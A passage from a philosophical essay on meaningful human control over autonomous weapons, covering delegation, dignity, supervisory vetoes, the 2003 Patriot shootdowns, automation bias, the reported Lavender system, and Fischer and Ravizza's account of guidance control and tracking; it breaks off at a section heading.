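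Di Nucci would probably object to this framing. In a guest post on the GAEI website, *Are drones out of control?*, he argues that delegating control normally increases it. His example is a bicycle lock, which guards his bicycle while he works better than he could by watching it all day. He thinks delegation to drones works the same way. He objects to drones on political grounds, because they make targeted killings more acceptable at home and abroad, and this would remain a problem however well people controlled them.

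The bicycle lock is a good but atypical example of delegation. It only has to secure the bicycle, and its owner wants that whoever comes along. A spring gun, which a householder rigs to fire when someone opens a door, also protects property while the owner is away, and may guard it very effectively. But it shoots burglars, firefighters and lost children alike. The householder has delegated both the job of guarding the house and the selection of the target.

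### When nobody can intervene

Frankfurt's example of the driver does not show that a commander controls a munition with no radio link. The commander may watch the sky and be prepared to call off the attack, but cannot do so. The munition is then more like a car whose brakes and steering have failed.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio agree, at least about autonomous drones. They imagine a political leader who approves the use of such drones and has no button to shut them down. They say the leader may be responsible for what the drones do but doesn't control them, or at any rate no longer does. So even though they defend delegation, they deny that there is control in the case that worries critics most.

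They set a less strict standard for the office lights. They think a department can control its lights without a shut-down button if its members can reverse the decision at a meeting. If university administrators imposed the lights and won't listen, the department has no control over them, however well they work. They suspect this judgement depends partly on the lights serving everyone's purposes. It surely also depends on how long a mistake can wait to be corrected. A corridor lit all night does little harm before the next meeting, but a munition may destroy the wrong vehicle within seconds.

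If a weapon that nobody can recall is ever under human control, somebody must exercise that control before launch. A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defends this possibility, though it does not state ICRC policy. People write the software of an autonomous weapon, and the software determines what the weapon does unless it malfunctions, so the post concludes that autonomous control *is* human control, whether or not anyone can intervene. A commander chooses between making a decision "live" and relying on a decision process that people specified earlier.

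The weapon's behaviour has a human origin, but that doesn't mean its user controls it. The tenant's locked thermostat in the previous section also carried out a human decision, the landlord's. Software engineers may have specified how a munition recognises trucks without hearing of the town where a commander uses it, and their decisions don't automatically become the commander's.

The ICRC post has a better answer than this first argument suggests, based on what the commander can reliably expect the weapon to do rather than on the fact that people programmed it. The post says that commanders should use autonomous weapons only so far as someone can show that the weapons will carry out the commander's intent and comply with the law. That may require a human to approve or supervise attacks in some situations and not in others. When a reader asked about a weapon that could keep learning, the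 reply was that developers would have to limit and test what it could learn. It remained unclear whether they must foresee every change or only keep the weapon's behaviour within acceptable bounds.

### Deciding close to the attack

In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell holds that a human must make the ultimate decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact", and proposes a treaty to require this. The legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher had argued that no new rule was necessary because people will always build and program the weapons. O'Connell replies that they admit this input could come long before the attack, but fail to address the implications. She thinks most people would agree that nobody is meaningfully involved in a killing if the only human contribution was to program a computer months or years earlier.

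O'Connell's legal argument starts from necessity. People may use lethal force only in exceptional circumstances, and what is necessary depends on the situation. Because situations change, this is a good reason to decide late whether to use force. A soldier who was fighting at noon may have surrendered by one o'clock, and a school bus may have driven onto a road that was empty.

But the reason concerns change, and elapsed time is only a rough guide to how much changes. A market street may change more in thirty seconds than a patch of open sea with only enemy warships on it does in ten minutes. A crew that fires a long-range missile at a fixed bunker an hour before impact might have a better idea of what its missile will hit than someone who releases a munition over that street. If necessity were the only concern, a commander could sometimes decide early by choosing circumstances unlikely to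 change.

O'Connell has another reason, which an unchanging situation doesn't remove. Even where the law permits a soldier to kill, she regards the decision as an act of conscience, and in rare cases conscience may demand defiance of the law. A person can hardly exercise conscience about an attack before knowing what it will involve. She adds that people should keep the decision even if scientists manage to replicate human conscience in a computer, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. (The later section on responsibility deals with that claim.)

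Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the rights to life and due process. He argues that they impose a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force unless a human has determined that doing so is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Human Rights Watch likewise asks for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) group Asaro with O'Connell as requiring a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They contrast this with Roorda's view that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures can preserve control (see the section on orders and planning).

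However, whether someone decides each case is separate from how late they decide. An officer who picks out one bunker on Monday for a strike on Thursday has considered that case days in advance. An operator who approves forty targets with one keystroke, a second before launch, has decided late but considered almost nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Horowitz and Scharre's example of someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. If the purpose of deciding late is to have someone judge the attack, a late decision made without judgement does not serve it.

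### Being killed without anyone considering it

Much of the demand for individual decisions rests on the idea that killing someone with a weapon violates their dignity unless a human being has considered that killing and judged it justified. On this view, even if a machine kills only combatants, they suffer a further wrong if no person weighed the decision.

Asaro holds that a person must make a considered and informed decision before taking human lives, and that an automated process can't supply this consideration. Kahn (2022), who takes a different approach, quotes Asaro's claim that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Heyns (2017), who had called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons while he was a UN special rapporteur, compares them with drones. Drone users are physically absent when the weapon fires, and users of autonomous weapons may be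 "psychologically" absent as well, because they don't make the decision on the spot. He sees this as a step in the depersonalisation of force. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges campaigners to put dignity first among the many arguments for a ban.

Defense One (2015) describes the dignity objection to autonomous weapons as puzzling at first, since killing is commonplace and these weapons might aim only at lawful targets. Armies already kill many people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner shelling a ridge doesn't know who is on it, and a soldier laying a mine may never learn whom it killed. If such deaths don't violate dignity, it isn't obvious why a death caused by a loitering munition should.

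Critics can answer that mines are a poor precedent. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, and O'Connell intends her proposal to cover certain existing weapons as well as new ones. Asaro concedes that some older weapons and practices arguably involve no direct human decision to kill, but he thinks autonomous weapons are qualitatively different because they remove human judgement from the start of an attack. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity can consistently object to mines too.

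Artillery is harder to dismiss. The commander has considered the particular attack, though not each person in the target area. The commander knows roughly where and when the shells will land, and can ask who is likely to be there and whether their deaths are justified. Critics can say that they want this kind of consideration, and that attacks by a munition roaming over a town for a day don't receive it.

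This answer raises a difficulty because it changes what someone has to consider. If dignity requires someone to consider each person, it rules out most artillery and a good deal of ordinary warfare. Requiring someone to consider only each attack allows artillery, but it may also allow an autonomous weapon within tight limits, since a commander who sends a munition over a small patch of sea for ten minutes can think about that attack as carefully as any gunner.

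Human rights law and the law of war set different standards for killing. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* separately discusses a duty to individuate force under human rights law and the scope for "categorical killing" under the law of war. Under human rights law, a police officer who shoots someone needs a reason concerning that person, such as an immediate threat to life. The law of war generally allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants because they are enemy combatants. The dignity argument is strongest for people who think the human rights standard should also apply in war, but many defenders of autonomous weapons would deny that it should.

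Another reply questions how much human killers contribute. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critiques that contrast machines with human soldiers, including the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. A frightened soldier firing into the dark may give the enemy little consideration. *Crimes of Dispassion* responds to this sort of argument by saying that supporters of autonomous weapons rely on an abstract and overly idealised picture. It argues that these weapons dehumanise both those who kill and those who die, and that they make killing more routine and easier to authorise. The comparison with artillery does not defeat this argument, because a practice that is already bad can get worse. But the argument depends partly on how soldiers and commanders behave, so it needs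 evidence of that behaviour.

If the dignity argument succeeds, it shows that a human ought to consider each killing, but not that a human who fails to do so lacks control. A murderer with a rifle may control exactly whom he kills without thinking about the victim's life, and a prison doctor might reflect deeply on an execution that she has no power to stop. The ICRC post makes the related suggestion that, if arguments about dignity persuade us, we should require some human involvement for its own sake rather than as part of control.

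### Some truck, or this truck

The artillery commander and the commander with the roaming munition decide different things. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the disarmament group Article 36, describes the new situation as one in which the people who decide on an attack do not specify when and where force is applied. The commander with the roaming munition chooses a target profile, which describes a kind of target, but does not choose the specific target.

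People often have this sort of control over everyday things. Someone who calls a taxi company controls that a taxi comes, but not which one. Similarly, a commander may control that some target of a given kind is struck without controlling which target is struck, or when and where. The ICRC post draws much the same contrast between selecting individual targets and making broader, "policy-like" decisions that software then applies.

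Suppose six trucks in an area fit a munition's target profile, and the munition will destroy the first one it finds. If the commander can only decide whether to launch it, that decision determines whether a truck is destroyed, assuming the munition works, but not which one. Seven outcomes are possible, since the munition could destroy any one of the six trucks or none. By Ashby's reasoning in the previous section, a commander with two options can't choose freely among seven outcomes. Now suppose the commander can also confine the munition to any one of six zones and knows that each zone contains one truck. The commander can then choose which truck to destroy by choosing a zone, without steering the munition or being able to recall it.

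A person can therefore control a particular attack by delegation, if the instructions are narrow enough to pick out one target. But the commander must know which truck is in which zone, and the trucks must stay there. If two of them swap places after launch, the munition will follow its instructions and destroy the wrong one. A delay matters here only because it gives the trucks time to move.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza draw a related distinction, which van de Poel and Sand explain. "The mayor was killed" is a *consequence-universal*, an outcome that might also have come about through someone else's act or a bolt of lightning. "The mayor was killed by me" is a *consequence-particular*, which includes how the outcome came about. For a consequence-particular, Fischer and Ravizza require that the person control some act and could reasonably be expected to believe that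 the consequence will or may result. In the case of the six trucks, the commander expects a truck to burn but may have no belief about the particular truck that does. The requirement could be read as foreseeing the loss of some truck or of that particular one, but on both readings it demands less than being able to choose the consequence.

It is often enough to control the kind of thing without choosing the particular one. A taxi passenger doesn't mind which car comes, because any of them will do. Similarly, a commander facing six identical ammunition trucks may have no reason to care which one is destroyed. But if one of them is carrying wounded prisoners, the commander does have a reason to care, and a sensor that recognises trucks by their shape won't detect the prisoners. The commander's control over the kind of target is therefore only as good as the match between the sensor's target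 profile and what makes a target legitimate.

On the dignity view, people are never interchangeable in this way, so even a perfect profile of enemy soldiers wouldn't be enough. Article 36 argues for a prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons, but insists that this alone would not address every concern. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for the same prohibition. Limiting the weapons to objects would prevent people from being targeted in their own right, but a munition that targets only tanks can still kill the crew without anyone having considered who was inside.

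## Supervising a weapon and being able to stop it

A munition that attacks whatever matches its target profile may still have a human supervisor who can call off an attack. Many people think such a supervisor keeps the weapon under human control even though software picks the targets. They see control as at least partly the power to make things turn out differently, which a supervisor with an abort button seems to have.

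### A car with two sets of controls

Suppose a driver turns right in an ordinary car. Because she steers the car to the right, Fischer and Ravizza say that she has *guidance control*. She could also have steered it to the left, so she has *regulative control* as well, which they define as guidance control together with the power to bring about a different outcome. (Guidance control has two conditions of its own, which the next section explains.)

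Supervising a weapon and being able to stop it usually go together, but Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes a driver who guides a car that she couldn't have made go anywhere else. She turns the wheel to the right and the car responds normally. But the steering has a fault she doesn't know about, and if she had tried to turn left, the car would have veered right in exactly the same way. In another version, a learner steers a driving-school car to the right, and an instructor with a second set of controls would have forced it to the right if the learner had shown any inclination to go another way. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, compares such drivers to the man in John Locke's example who stays in a room for his own reasons, not knowing that the door is locked.

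Fischer is interested in the learner, but the instructor matters more for weapons. A supervisor with a veto is in the instructor's position, because the weapon steers and the supervisor can override it.

An instructor who never touches the controls doesn't have regulative control over the turn, because regulative control includes guidance and the learner is guiding the car. But Fischer extends guidance control to omissions. An instructor who considers braking but decides against it can have guidance control of her failure to brake, if a good reason could have led her to brake and braking would have stopped the car. If she was also free to brake, she had regulative control over whether the car stopped. A supervisor who watches an attack and lets it go ahead could control it in the same way.

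The comparison is imperfect, because the learner driver is a person who can be held responsible for the turn. If the supervisor of a weapon doesn't control an attack, there may be no other person who does.

A supervisor who can only veto an attack also has less control than a driving instructor with a full second set of controls. The instructor can steer the car, but the supervisor can only allow the attack the weapon has selected or stop it. She can't redirect the munition to another target or make it detect one it has missed. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, most participants in the international debate agree that human control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the final moment.

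### What a veto needs

A supervisor needs more than an abort button to have even this limited power. She needs *information* about what the weapon is going to attack, some of it independent of the weapon's own conclusions. If her screen shows only a red symbol labelled "hostile", she has nothing to check the label against. She needs enough *time* to notice a mistake, decide and act. She also needs to *understand* the weapon well enough to know where it tends to go wrong. If the sensor confuses tractors with armoured vehicles and nobody has told her, she won't know to check for that mistake.

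The supervisor must have the *authority* to stop the attack. A corporal who has to ask a colonel first can't make that decision alone, and asking takes time. A corporal who has the authority but expects punishment for every target that escapes may not use it. Finally, the command must reach the weapon, and the weapon must obey it. This requires a *working link*, which the enemy has good reason to jam.

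Since all five conditions must hold at once, a veto can be much less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held in 90% of attacks and failed independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

One of Fischer's examples resembles the case where only the link fails. John sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks he could easily save the child, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he got there. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to, since the child would have drowned anyway. Suppose a supervisor likewise sees a munition turn towards an ambulance and doesn't press the stop button because she doesn't care. If the enemy has already jammed the link, she controls whether she presses the button but not whether the munition hits the ambulance.

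Published lists of conditions differ mainly in how much they require. Horowitz and Scharre want operators to make informed, conscious decisions with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they want armies to test the weapons and train the operators properly. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asks for more. He says whoever starts an attack should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" at that time and be able to react to anything that has changed since the planning. They should also take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and have some means of stopping it quickly.

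"Full" awareness is a very high standard. The fighter pilot in Horowitz and Scharre's example, who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, surely doesn't meet it. They would count that against the standard, but Sharkey could accept that the pilot lacks meaningful control.

### A time budget

The time a supervisor has to decide depends partly on how quickly the threat arrives and how long the weapon takes to respond. In an example with invented numbers, a ship detects a missile 7 km away, closing at 700 metres per second, so the missile will arrive in 10 seconds. The defence system takes 2 seconds to classify the missile and alert the operator, and the interceptor needs 3 seconds to launch and reach it. That leaves 5 seconds for a human decision. If four missiles arrive together and the operator considers them one at a time, each gets 1.25 seconds.

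In general, the time for each decision is

(distance ÷ speed − alerting time − firing time) ÷ number of alerts.

| Detection distance | Time to impact | Left for decisions | For each of four alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km | 10 s | 5 s | 1.25 s |
| 14 km | 20 s | 15 s | 3.75 s |
| 31.5 km | 45 s | 40 s | 10 s |

Doubling the detection distance triples the time for decisions, because alerting and firing take no longer than before. Improving the radar may therefore increase human control more than improving the screen. Adding operators would also help, since four people handling one missile each would have 5 seconds to decide. But the enemy can reverse these gains by sending faster missiles or more of them.

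When time runs out, the outcome depends on the system's default. Suppose the operator spends all 5 seconds on the first alert. If the system needs her approval to fire, it does nothing about the other three missiles, and they may sink the ship. If it fires unless she vetoes, it launches three interceptors at objects that nobody has examined, one of which could be an airliner. Navies that expect missiles may accept that risk, but firing by default makes much less sense for a munition circling over a town, where holding fire usually does little harm.

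### Sharkey's levels of supervision

Sharkey adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machinery, and gives a verdict on each of its five levels.

| Level | Division of work | Human role | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | In the loop | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
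| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | In the loop | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without human involvement | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

Sharkey objects even to level 3, where a human must approve every attack, though many people would be satisfied with that. His reasons are psychological. He distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic kind we use for riding a bicycle. Automatic reasoning settles on an answer without looking for alternatives and ignores missing evidence. Someone who glances at a man firing a rifle may take him for an enemy and not notice the wolf among his goats. Deliberate reasoning can correct this, but it needs attention and is easy to disrupt. A person who only has to say yes to a computer's suggestion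 will probably not deliberate. A ranked list at level 2 carries a similar risk, because people tend to choose the top option.

Sharkey objects to level 4 partly because an attack that goes ahead unless somebody stops it reverses the legal presumption in favour of protecting civilians. He also objects to how little time the supervisor has to veto the attack, but that time limit is part of his definition of the level. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly different version of the scale, in which the level 4 supervisor can override the weapon's choices and abort the attack, with no time limit. If an operator had ten minutes to veto an attack, only Sharkey's first objection would apply.

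Amoroso and Tamburrini also propose rules that link the required kind of control to the circumstances, including where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its tasks. Under such rules, a veto could be enough for a weapon defending a ship against missiles but not for one used over a town. Sharkey's verdicts apply in all circumstances, and his verdict on level 4 would rule out some of the ship defences that navies already rely on.

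### The Patriot crews of 2003

Sharkey cites the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, as his example of the damage done by hurried vetoes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 (he gives the year as 2004), Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The inquiries into the Tornado's loss provide unusually good evidence about supervision, but this evidence only partly fits his account.

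On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no reply, so all its criteria for the classification were met. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew then launched a missile, which hit a British Tornado aircraft and killed both men aboard. The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

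The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several causes, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and the Patriot's programmed criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The board also found the rules of engagement too weak to prevent such a mistake. The battery also lacked its full communications because vital parts were still on their way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal describes this as operating in "autonomous mode", which here means that the battery was isolated from other units, not that its missiles fired themselves.

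The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats.

This crew fired the missile, so the case looks more like approval than a veto. They had authority, a working system and far more time than the ship's operator in the invented example. But they lacked independent information and had been trained to rely on the machine's classification. Refusing would have been hard in any case, because if the symbol was right, a crew that held fire risked being killed by the incoming missile.

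American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline. That seems fair to the crew, but it doesn't mean they controlled the attack in any strong sense. They could have stopped it, but all the information they had gave them reason not to.

Less is clear about the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in April. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, classes the incident as another misclassification followed by human approval to fire. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that people had worried about the Patriot's reliability and performance long before the war.

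### Trusting the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment on a simulated flight task, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid with people who had none. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when reliable instruments in front of them showed something else.

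Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, used an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight to study the problem. Sharkey reports that operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when it was wrong. He relies on this finding to reject level 3.

The result doesn't show that operators who approve the computer's recommendations do worse overall. Suppose the computer is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a careful person working alone is right in 90. An operator who accepts every recommendation will be right more often than the careful person, which might satisfy an army that wants accuracy. But she adds nothing to the computer's accuracy and has no control over its errors, because she also approves the five recommendations that are wrong.

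Automation bias varies from person to person. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with advice from a decision aid, which the researchers described as either human or AI, and as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, the aid's described competence and people's general trust in AI also affected the answers.

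The middle of the curve is a problem for armies. If soldiers resemble these participants, a short course on AI could turn sceptics into people who trust the machine too much, and only longer training would help. But soldiers may respond differently from members of the public who answer a survey and are in no danger. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. The stakes were very high for the Patriot crew, but to them distrusting the machine looked like the dangerous option.

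### Lavender

The best-known recent dispute over human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly listed people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender dropped no bombs and people approved the strikes, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. If the reports are accurate, it belongs at Sharkey's level 3 and shows that a person can approve an attack without controlling much about it.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that early in the war an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

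The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal definitions. The disagreement is hard to settle because the officers are anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system or the approval records.

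If the officers are right, the check could catch few of the errors. Confirming that a target is male will reveal that the machine has listed a woman, but not that it has mistaken a policeman, or a man who has inherited someone's phone, for a militant. At 20 seconds per name, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. No incoming missile imposed that limit, and the army could have spent an hour on each name by assigning more people or attacking fewer targets.

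If the army is right, officers used a computer to help them reach their own conclusions, which is much closer to Sharkey's level 2. An organisation chart might look the same in both cases, with a human approving every strike.

### Whether the interface erodes control

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that giving supervisors more time, better information and better training would be enough. She rejects the assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool. Operators work inside a system of sensors, software and screens, which affects what they notice and which options they consider. So when a supervisor assesses the machine's proposal, the machine has already influenced their judgement.

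One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help the crews of ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. The software presents "objects of interest", and a crew member chooses from them. The army stresses that the machine can't pull the trigger, but the crew member may not think to ask about anything in the landscape that the software hasn't picked out.

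Schwarz argues that three kinds of limit make this worse. People treat an opaque machine as an expert and themselves as novices. They also know too little about how it reached its advice. An operator may know a commander's training and prejudices, and so have some idea when to object to a dubious order, but she doesn't know an algorithm in this way. Speed also discourages deliberation, because armies buy these systems to attack faster, and a system that keeps predicting what will happen next makes action seem urgent. Schwarz fears that operators who rarely exercise moral judgement will eventually lose the skill. She still considers a legal requirement of meaningful human control useful as a defence against the push for more autonomy.

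Horowitz and Scharre's account suggests a reply, since it includes the design of the weapon and the training of its operators in control. If operators tend to accept every recommendation on a screen, engineers can redesign the screen. Schwarz grants that training and long experience might overcome this deference, but adds that AI systems need frequent updates, and an operator may never form an accurate picture of software that keeps changing. An army could respond by freezing the software during an operation and retraining crews after each update. The drawback is that it would sometimes fight with software whose faults it already knew how to fix.

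There is also some evidence that interface design helps. Schwarz mentions a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had made it bad on purpose to test a method of explaining a network's decisions. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. When the students also saw which parts of each picture the network had used, only 3 trusted it. These were trained people with time to think, so the result is weak evidence about a crew under fire, but it counts against the idea that an interface can only weaken judgement.

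Schwarz goes too far in saying that the results of working with AI are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions", since some of Horowitz and Kahn's participants leaned against machine decisions. Her point about speed is harder to answer, because most of the remedies take time, which the buyers want to save. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn that the desire for a battlefield advantage could push militaries towards weapons with less human control.

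### A supervisor who would never intervene

Suppose a supervisor watches a thousand attacks and vetoes none of them. Her record doesn't show whether she controlled them, because the weapon may have chosen correctly every time. Her control depends on what she would have done if it had chosen wrongly. Similarly, Frankfurt's driver, who lets the car coast downhill, guides it only because he is prepared to brake.

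A supervisor might fail to veto for very different reasons. One looks at every picture and would stop an attack on an ambulance, but no ambulance ever appears. She has control but has had no occasion to use it. Another would see the ambulance and allow the attack because she doesn't care who dies. On Dennett's definition she has control too, since she can stop the attack or allow it as she wishes, even though her wishes are terrible. A third presses "continue" whenever the screen lights up. Pressing "abort" would stop the attack, but nothing on the screen would ever lead her to press it. Calling this control seems wrong, since what happens no longer depends on anything she thinks about the target.

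A fourth supervisor is harder to classify. She calmly lets every attack proceed, but if she began to consider a veto, she would panic and be unable to move. Fischer discusses a similar case, in which a man decides not to save a drowning child. The man doesn't know that if he had started to consider saving the child, an irresistible desire to do something else would have overcome him. Fischer thinks the man has guidance control of his failure to save the child, and is responsible for it, because the irresistible desire played no part in what he actually did.

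The philosopher Alison McIntyre objects to this view with the case of a guest who politely declines a dish of fried crickets. The guest doesn't know that if he had looked more closely, he would have been too revolted to eat any. McIntyre finds it implausible that he is responsible for not eating them. Fischer replies that the revulsion, too, played no part in the guest's decision.

Even if guidance control is enough to hold the fourth supervisor responsible, it isn't enough to protect the people in the ambulance. They need a supervisor who could actually have stopped the munition. An army that puts people on the loop to prevent mistakes therefore has to find out whether they would intervene.

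Airports test their screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording how often the screeners notice them. An army could plant false targets in exercises, such as an ambulance that the software has labelled as a missile launcher, and count how often operators veto the attack. The results would be more informative than a signature on a form, though operators may behave differently when they suspect a test, and examiners can test only for mistakes they have thought of.

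## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

A supervisor who presses "continue" whatever appears on her screen does not respond to good reasons for stopping, such as an ambulance in the munition's path. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make responsiveness to reasons central to their account of meaningful human control, the most developed in philosophy. They think people can control a weapon they neither steer nor watch, provided its behaviour depends in the right way on human reasons and a suitable person can answer for it.

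### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the account of human control in Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The learner in the dual-control car had guidance control of her right turn even though the instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had not turned. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by the process that led her to turn, which they call the *mechanism* of the action, rather than by what else she could have made happen. A mechanism might be ordinary deliberation, a habit or an irresistible craving. A person has guidance control of an action if its mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

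In Veluwenkamp's (2022) summary, a responsive mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. A man with severe agoraphobia may know that he should go out and help someone in the street, and still be unable to leave the house. He lacks guidance control because his phobia stops him acting on the reason he recognises. A thief usually has guidance control, even if he ignores most reasons not to steal, because some reasons would have stopped him.

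The mechanism must also be the person's own, which Fischer and Ravizza take to mean that she has taken responsibility for it. She must see from her evidence that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the coin falls at random and she chose to rely on it, so she can't blame it for the result. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons competently, but he fails this condition because somebody else implanted the process by which he decides.

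### Counting the weapon as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza are mostly concerned with processes inside one person's mind or brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to artefacts, drawing on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a mind can extend into the body and the tools around it. If so, an autonomous weapon can be part of the mechanism through which a commander acts. We can then ask whether the whole arrangement, including the operators, the screens and the software, responds to reasons and whose mechanism it is, just as we would ask about a person's deliberation.

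This account of control depends on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Libertarians about free will think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes, so they might conclude that responsibility for a decision ends as soon as a person hands it to a machine. For compatibilists, whether it ends depends on how the machine works and how people use it.

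Extending the mechanism to include a weapon's software changes the theory, however. In Fischer and Ravizza's cases, the person whose mechanism responds to reasons also owns that mechanism. With a weapon, these may be different people. The software might respond to reasons that a legislator laid down, while only an engineer understands it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the account to scientific research and interprets it as allowing for this, so that there is control as long as the conditions hold for some of the many people involved.

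Control over a weapon also requires more responsiveness than blaming a person does. A soldier who fires on an ambulance may deserve blame even if he would have held fire in only one such case out of ten, since that one case shows he could have. But nobody would say that a weapon that spared one ambulance in ten was under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the right response in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, and accept that someone will have to set a threshold for each purpose.

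### Tracking the facts

The machine version of responsiveness is the *tracking* condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. In their example, a viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is the champion. He is right, but rain had interrupted play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, yet he doesn't know who won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

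Nozick's remedy was to require that the belief vary with the fact. Applied to a weapon system and the presence of children at a target, this gives two conditions:

- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

Nozick's conditionals concern what the system would do if the situation were different. In elementary logic, by contrast, "if children are present, the system registers them" counts as true whenever no children are present, so a weapon that had never been near a child would automatically satisfy it.

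This makes tracking different from accuracy. Suppose an army tests two sensors at 1,000 sites, and children are present at ten of them.

| Sensor | Sites with children that it detects | False alarms at the other 990 sites | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on "no children" | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Working but imperfect | 9 of 10 | 99 | 90% |

The broken sensor is right more often, but it tracks nothing, because its reading would be the same whatever was at the site. An army that bought sensors by overall accuracy would choose the broken one.

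Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the example of the network, mentioned in the previous section, that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. It was tracking snow rather than wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Because its makers deliberately built it to make this mistake, the example illustrates a failure of tracking but does not show how often ordinary training produces one. A weapon could fail in the same way. If its software recognised ambulances only by their white paint, it would spare every clean ambulance on the test range but attack one covered in mud.

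It is less clear how wide a range of imagined circumstances to consider. For the wolf classifier, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for correct answers across "a great variety of possible worlds". Yet they also think designers can improve tracking by simplifying the machine's environment. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends a munition over open sea for ten minutes has a stronger claim to control if the navy has closed and checked the area. The munition would still attack a fishing boat of the wrong shape, but there is only a remote possibility that one would be there. Deciding when a possibility is remote enough to ignore takes judgement, and a fishing crew would probably insist on a lower probability than an admiral would.

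### Tracking moral reasons

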